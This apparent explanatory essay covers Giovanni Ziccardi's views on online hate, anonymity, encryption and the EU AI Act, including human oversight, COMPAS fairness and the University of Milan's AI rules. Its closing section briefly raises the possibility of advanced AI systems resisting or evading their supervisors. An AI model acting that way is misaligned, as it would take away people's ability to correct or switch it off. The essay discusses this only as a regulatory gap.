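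The working group wanted standard procedures for reporting and removing content, and a quick way for users to appeal a deletion to an independent body made up of people. It also called for openness about algorithms, risk assessments by dominant platforms, new powers for independent authorities, and better access to data for researchers. Platforms could still remove harmful but lawful posts under clear rules, but only a court could declare a post illegal. The proposals are the group's, not Ziccardi's own, though he presents them with evident sympathy. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, contains versions of most of them.

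### Data after death and online fraud

Because data persist, they also outlive people, and families and platforms must then decide what to keep. *Il libro digitale dei morti* (2017), Ziccardi's book on this subject, covers memory, mourning and forgetting on social networks. In his later work on hate, he doubts that any right to be forgotten can guarantee complete deletion, and he advises people to think before they release data.

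*Dati avvelenati* ("Poisoned data", 2024) is about fraud, viruses and fakes. Ponte Di Pino (2024), in *Falsità in rete* ("Falsehood online"), writes that the book causes anxiety from the first line to the last. It covers romance scams, intimate images that people publish to take revenge on former partners, and crimes against children and the elderly, among other subjects. Ziccardi reports that criminals made ten million fake calls in a year through iSpoof, a service that let callers display someone else's number, such as a bank's. In 2016 he had complained about people who saw nothing online but bullies, stalkers and fraudsters, and a book this frightening could encourage them. Still, warning people about scams is different from demanding control of the network, and it fits his old belief that users need to know the risks.

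### Anonymity for dissidents and abusers

Ziccardi defends online anonymity, although it helps fraudsters and abusers. He argues that real anonymity is hard to achieve online. Most abusers only feel anonymous, and they feel safe because they know the authorities will try to identify people only in serious cases. Others, including some who hold public office, insult people under their own names. Banning anonymity would therefore do little about ordinary abuse. He also argues that the most determined terrorists and haters would evade a ban, while political activity would suffer, especially in countries moving towards democracy.

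If anonymity is hard to achieve, it does not protect dissidents well either, and if Tor makes it achievable, abusers can use Tor too. Ziccardi's argument still holds because anonymity takes effort. Someone who posts an insult in a rage rarely takes precautions, but a dissident who risks prison has every reason to, and so does a committed stalker. A ban would therefore hurt the dissident and miss most of the abuse. Ziccardi's position does require him to accept that some careful abusers will escape.

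His account is also compatible with a weaker argument for requiring real names. He agrees that people behave worse when they feel anonymous, even when they aren't, so a real-name rule might improve their behaviour by removing that feeling. How much it would help depends on how many abusers already use their own names, and he gives no figures. Identifying offenders more often in less serious cases would better address the problem he describes. But a quick procedure for identifying abusers would also help a powerful politician identify a critic, and Ziccardi does not propose one.

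Encryption is easier to defend against concerns about online hate because most of the abuse Ziccardi describes is public, and encryption protects private messages. Closed groups on services such as WhatsApp are the hard cases, and he notes that extremists can use them to stay in constant contact. A trojan on one suspect's phone lets the police read these messages without weakening everyone else's encryption. As encryption spreads, investigators will want to use trojans more often, so defenders of encryption such as Ziccardi have a particular interest in strict limits on police hacking.

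## What does he say about AI and its regulation?

Ziccardi supports the AI Act, though he doubts that the European Union can enforce it well. His fullest account is "Una lettura dell'Artificial Intelligence Act" ("A reading of the Artificial Intelligence Act"), a chapter in *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), edited by Basile, Biasi and colleagues. He calls the Act an epochal step and the most important law of the European Parliament's last term, but much of the chapter is about what could go wrong.

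### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act is risk-based, so duties increase with the harm a system could do. Ziccardi describes four levels. The Act bans some uses, such as harmful manipulation and indiscriminate real-time facial recognition in public places. High-risk systems, including certain systems used in healthcare, hiring, education and justice, must meet strict requirements. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to be identified as AI, and companies can sell minimal-risk systems without special restrictions.

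The risk level depends more on how a system is used than on its technology. Software that helps a judge research the law or apply it to the facts is high-risk, as Maffei (2026) explains in *L'AI Act e il sistema giustizia*, but software that only removes names from judgments is not. The same language model could do both jobs. A system on the high-risk list can also be exempt if its provider shows that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. This exemption never covers systems that profile people.

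General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are subject to separate rules that do not fit neatly into the four levels. Ziccardi mentions ChatGPT and the Chinese system DeepSeek as developments that regulators could not foresee, but he does not discuss the rules for such models.

### Five other ways to regulate AI

Ziccardi compares the risk-based approach with five alternatives.

| Approach | How it works | Advantage, in his view | His objection |
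|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | Developers and users follow broad principles and work out the details | Adapts quickly to new technology | Vague and hard to enforce |
| Sector rules | Health, finance and public security each have their own rules | Precise where the stakes are high | Fragments the law, although AI cuts across sectors |
| Accountability | Developers and users must show that they meet safety and ethical criteria, but choose how | Flexible for companies | Depends on real checks and penalties |
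| Voluntary certification | Companies decide whether to meet a standard, as with ISO certificates | Encourages compliance without imposing it | Less ethical companies may stay out |
| Product safety | AI follows rules like those for medical devices and machinery | Builds on a tested model | Fixed standards do not suit a technology that keeps changing |

Ziccardi does not clearly favour one approach. He thinks accountability or certification might have been more flexible than the risk-based approach, and sector rules more precise. But he notes that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had already used the risk-based approach with fairly good results. He gives the United States as an example of both general principles and sector rules, so these approaches can evidently coexist.

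The AI Act also combines risk-based regulation with product safety, which undermines Ziccardi's contrast between the two. Under Article 6, as Maffei explains, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under listed EU product laws and needs an outside conformity assessment before sale. Software that reads scans inside a medical device is a likely example. Ziccardi himself writes that systems used in healthcare, transport and justice need detailed conformity assessments. The EU therefore used risk to decide which systems must go through procedures borrowed from product law.

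His objection to fixed standards then applies to the Act. The Act partly addresses this objection by requiring providers of high-risk systems to keep identifying and reducing risks after they are in use. Ziccardi describes this duty later in the chapter but does not connect it to his objection.

### From ethical principles to legal duties

In 2018 the European Commission set up an expert group on AI, which published its ethics guidelines a year later. Ziccardi draws four principles from them: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and transparency. The group also set seven practical requirements, including human oversight and good data governance. Recital 27 of the AI Act lists these seven as non-binding principles. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties by itself.

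Ziccardi argues that the principles nevertheless entered the Act "indirectly", through its binding articles. He connects autonomy with the rules against manipulation, prevention of harm with the risk levels, and fairness with the checks on systems used in hiring, credit and education. The transparency principle led to duties to document how a system works and to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

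Ziccardi considers human oversight the most complex duty in the regulation. A person must be able to step in and correct the system in real time, which is difficult when a process is highly automated. He recommends clear monitoring screens and periodic reviews.

These would make intervention possible but not necessarily likely. For example, a recruiter overseeing software that sorts 2,000 job applications a day would need more than five and a half hours to spend ten seconds on each, and she would probably come to trust the software's results. Article 26 requires organisations to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but none of these would give her more time.

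Ziccardi also considers risk management very demanding, because it requires trained staff and constant updating, and he expects cybersecurity to be expensive. He considers technical documentation complex but manageable with good audits. He thinks explaining a decision to a system's users is technically easier, but hard in language they understand. He considers telling people they are talking to a chatbot relatively simple and compares it to a privacy notice. These are his estimates as a lawyer, and he gives no figures on costs or compliance to support them.

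His scheme could mislead a company about manipulation. He lists preventing hidden manipulation among the duties for limited-risk systems and treats it as a matter of careful interface design. But Article 5 bans manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Ziccardi includes harmful manipulation among the banned uses earlier in the chapter, so this is probably loose organisation rather than a different reading of the law.

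### The University of Milan's ten rules

Ziccardi's practical example of turning ethics into rules comes from his own university, the University of Milan. Its governing bodies approved ten principles on AI on 17 December 2024. Ziccardi and Pierluigi Perri presented them on 3 February 2025, according to the programme of *AI Day della Statale* (2025).

Ziccardi helped write the rules, although in the chapter he credits only the university's AI working group. In *Intelligenza Artificiale e Avvocatura*, a handbook from a Milan Bar course, Vaciago reports that Ziccardi was actively involved in the university's AI policy and told the lawyers about drafting the ten points. The university also lists him in its AI group, as a permanent member of the Ethics Committee. It is unclear which of the points are his.

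The University of Milan's *Governing Artificial Intelligence within the University* requires students who use AI for a thesis to disclose it and to state at least the database they queried, the search terms or queries they entered and the tools they used. A student who asked a chatbot to find and summarise judgments on online hate would therefore name the chatbot and report her prompts. The requirement to name the database suits a legal database better than a chatbot, because chatbot users rarely know what texts the developer trained it on.

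If the same student interviewed victims of hate, she could not normally paste in transcripts that reveal their religion or health. The rules prohibit entering "sensitive" personal data and anything that could harm the university, such as confidential minutes, commercially valuable information and material connected with its intellectual property. The university can make an exception for data that someone strictly needs to enter for their work, but it must carry out an evaluation first. AI tools that the university has not approved also need an evaluation before anyone uses them.

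The Italian preamble states that the aim is to promote good use rather than bind people, but the last point requires the whole academic community to comply. The ten points contain no penalties. The University of Milan has since added three annexes with guidelines on teaching, research and administration, according to its *Governing AI within the University*.

### AI in courts and law offices

Ziccardi told the Milan lawyers that the ten rules could be a model for other organisations, since they overlap with the bar's own charter and with many company policies. According to Vaciago, he argued that ethical principles have to come first with generative AI because it changes daily, whereas the internet and social media gave regulators some time to adapt. He also insisted that people who use AI are responsible for the result, so a lawyer who gives a client bad advice cannot blame the software.

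He also wanted lawyers to know when not to use AI. Vaciago's examples are sophisticated legal argument, trial strategy and delicate negotiations, where the value lies in human judgement and sensitivity that supposedly no machine can equal. This is a weak basis for a lasting rule, because AI systems are improving quickly and nobody at the talk is reported to have tested the claim. Responsibility is a better basis, because a client can hold a lawyer to account for a bad strategy however good the software becomes.

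Judges face a similar temptation to rely on software. *Legal informatics, computer ethics and artificial intelligence* (Ziccardi, 2025) covers "robo-judges", legal expert systems, decision-support software and the AI ethics principles of the EU, the OECD and UNESCO. According to the abstract, he also discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. He sees it as evidence of bias in algorithmic sentencing and proposes regulation to ensure fairness and transparency.

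The COMPAS dispute also shows why fairness is hard to define. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. The developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups, which can be true even if ProPublica's finding is correct.

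Suppose 50 out of 100 people in group A will reoffend, but only 20 out of 100 in group B. In both groups, the program identifies 70 per cent of those who will reoffend, and 70 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend. It flags 50 people in group A, 15 of them wrongly, and 20 people in group B, six of them wrongly. It therefore wrongly flags 30 per cent of the people in group A who would not reoffend (15 of 50), but only 7.5 per cent of those in group B (6 of 80). Transparency would let a court see this difference, but someone would still have to decide which kind of equality matters more.

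The AI Act bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It allows systems that support a human assessment based on objective facts connected to a crime. COMPAS also uses criminal history, so a similar program in Europe would probably be classed as high-risk rather than banned.

Ziccardi has also commented on AI outside the legal world, in Corrado and Pasta's *Intelligenza artificiale e sapienza del cuore* ("Artificial intelligence and the wisdom of the heart"), a collection of responses to Pope Francis's January 2024 message of the same name. Francis wrote that AI was radically changing information and communication and, through them, some of the foundations of life in society. Ziccardi's chapter on AI ethics touches on the related problem of disinformation.

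### His worries about the Act, and why he supports it

Ziccardi thinks the Act's paperwork could be a heavy burden for small and medium-sized companies. A five-person company that sells hiring software has far fewer customers than a multinational over whom to spread the cost of documentation and testing. He does not mention that the Act lets small companies provide simplified technical documentation, which eases the documentation burden.

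He also doubts that the authorities will be able to enforce the rules. Each EU country needs supervisors, but countries differ in money and technical expertise. Ziccardi explicitly presents this doubt as his own opinion, but he attributes the complaint that the Act will slow innovation to politicians and the technology industry.

He also reports the criticism that the rules could become obsolete because lawmakers cannot anticipate every new kind of AI, and he expects repeated updates. Europe could also end up alone with its standards. He describes the American approach as mostly self-regulation, which speeds up innovation but may protect users less, and the Chinese approach as strict regulation aimed mainly at social control. If neither country follows the EU, European companies will have to meet stricter rules than their competitors.

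He still supports the Act because he shares its aim of putting fundamental rights at the centre of regulation. He thinks it could increase public trust in AI and give other countries a model, and he hopes it will stimulate the development of safe and reliable AI rather than hold innovation back. He argues for the Act's aims but offers little evidence that its particular duties will achieve them. In 2016, by contrast, he complained that Italy had too many internet rules, but he was objecting mainly to restrictions on what people do online, whereas the AI Act mostly regulates the organisations that build and use AI systems.

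### Does the Act protect people?

Ziccardi worries mainly about burdens and enforcement. In *Fiducia nelle istituzioni* ("Trust in institutions"), the lawyer Enrico Pelino (2024) argues that the Act gives too little to the people it is supposed to protect. He thinks it is centred on the market, despite its language about putting people first, and is in some respects a step backwards for citizens' rights.

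The two lawyers interpret recital 27 differently. Ziccardi thinks its ethical principles reached the binding articles indirectly. Pelino considers the recital a demotion, because the European Parliament had proposed a binding article listing general principles for all AI systems, and the final text moved them to a non-binding recital. He accepts that some of them reappear in individual articles. But a general binding principle would be more useful than a recital to someone challenging an AI system in court.

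Pelino's other main objection is that the Act gives individuals only two rights, both narrow. They can complain to a market surveillance authority, and in some cases they can ask for an explanation of a decision. For example, a bank might reject a woman's loan application after an AI system gives her a low credit score. Ziccardi emphasises the bank's and the provider's duties to document and supervise the system, while Pelino asks what the woman can do. Her complaint would follow EU product conformity rules, which lack the GDPR's three-month time limit for a response. She could demand an explanation only from the organisation using the system, which may argue that the score was only a recommendation.

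On individual remedies, Pelino's criticism is more precise than Ziccardi's praise. The claim that the Act is a step backwards is harder to defend, because the GDPR still applies and Pelino himself thinks its right to an explanation may be broader than the Act's. The woman keeps her GDPR rights, even if the Act adds little to them. He also praises the Act's articles on data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity.

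They disagree most sharply about systems that infer emotions. Ziccardi mentions emotion recognition when he explains how transparency and safeguards against manipulation protect people's autonomy. Pelino objects to the practice itself because it intrudes on mental privacy even when it is accurate, and he criticises the Act for banning it only in workplaces and schools.

### What has happened since

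Ziccardi expected full implementation of the AI Act to take five years. The main timetable was shorter. Casonato (2025) wrote in *AI Act* that the high-risk rules would apply from the summer of 2026 or 2027, although the Act gives some older public-sector systems until 2030. The European Commission then proposed a "digital omnibus" that would simplify the rules and postpone many of the high-risk duties. It was still a proposal when Maffei wrote in 2026.

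The omnibus proposal supports Ziccardi's prediction that the Act would need changes, but not quite for the reason he gave. He thought new technology might overtake the rules. The proposal mainly responds to the difficulty of applying them, so it fits his worry about complexity better.

His doubts about enforcement apply less to the largest AI developers, because the Commission supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For most other AI systems, enforcement still depends heavily on the national authorities that worried him.

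Italy's own AI law, *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), came into force on 10 October 2025. Cleary Gottlieb's *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025) describes it as the first national law in the EU to accompany the AI Act. Ziccardi had written that the EU chose a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, to avoid fragmented rules. National laws can bring some of that fragmentation back. The Commission sent Italy formal objections to the draft in November 2024, as Burelli (2025) reports in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"*.

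The Italian law is close to Ziccardi's views on professional work. It reserves decisions about the law, the facts and the evidence to judges, and it gives AI only a supporting role in the professions, as Mancino (2025) reports in *Non serve nascondersi*. The law also punishes spreading deceptive deepfakes with one to five years in prison and allows heavier penalties for people who use AI to commit crimes, whereas in 2016 Ziccardi opposed both new offences and heavier penalties for online crimes. The criminal lawyer Daniele Loglio, quoted by Mancino, fears that the law is too vague because it borrows concepts from the AI Act, which lawmakers designed to regulate a market.

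### Control over advanced AI

Ziccardi describes human oversight as a person's ability to check and correct the decisions of a system used in, say, hiring or healthcare. The Milan rules also require that someone can switch a system off. Both assume that the system will not resist or evade its supervisors. Ziccardi's chapter does not discuss whether people could lose control of very advanced AI systems.

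Recital 110 of the AI Act touches on this danger, mentioning problems of control among the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. Ziccardi leaves out that part of the Act. Vaciago's account of his talk and the abstract of his AI ethics chapter don't mention the danger either. He was writing and speaking mainly for lawyers who have to apply current rules, so his silence is not evidence that he dismisses it.
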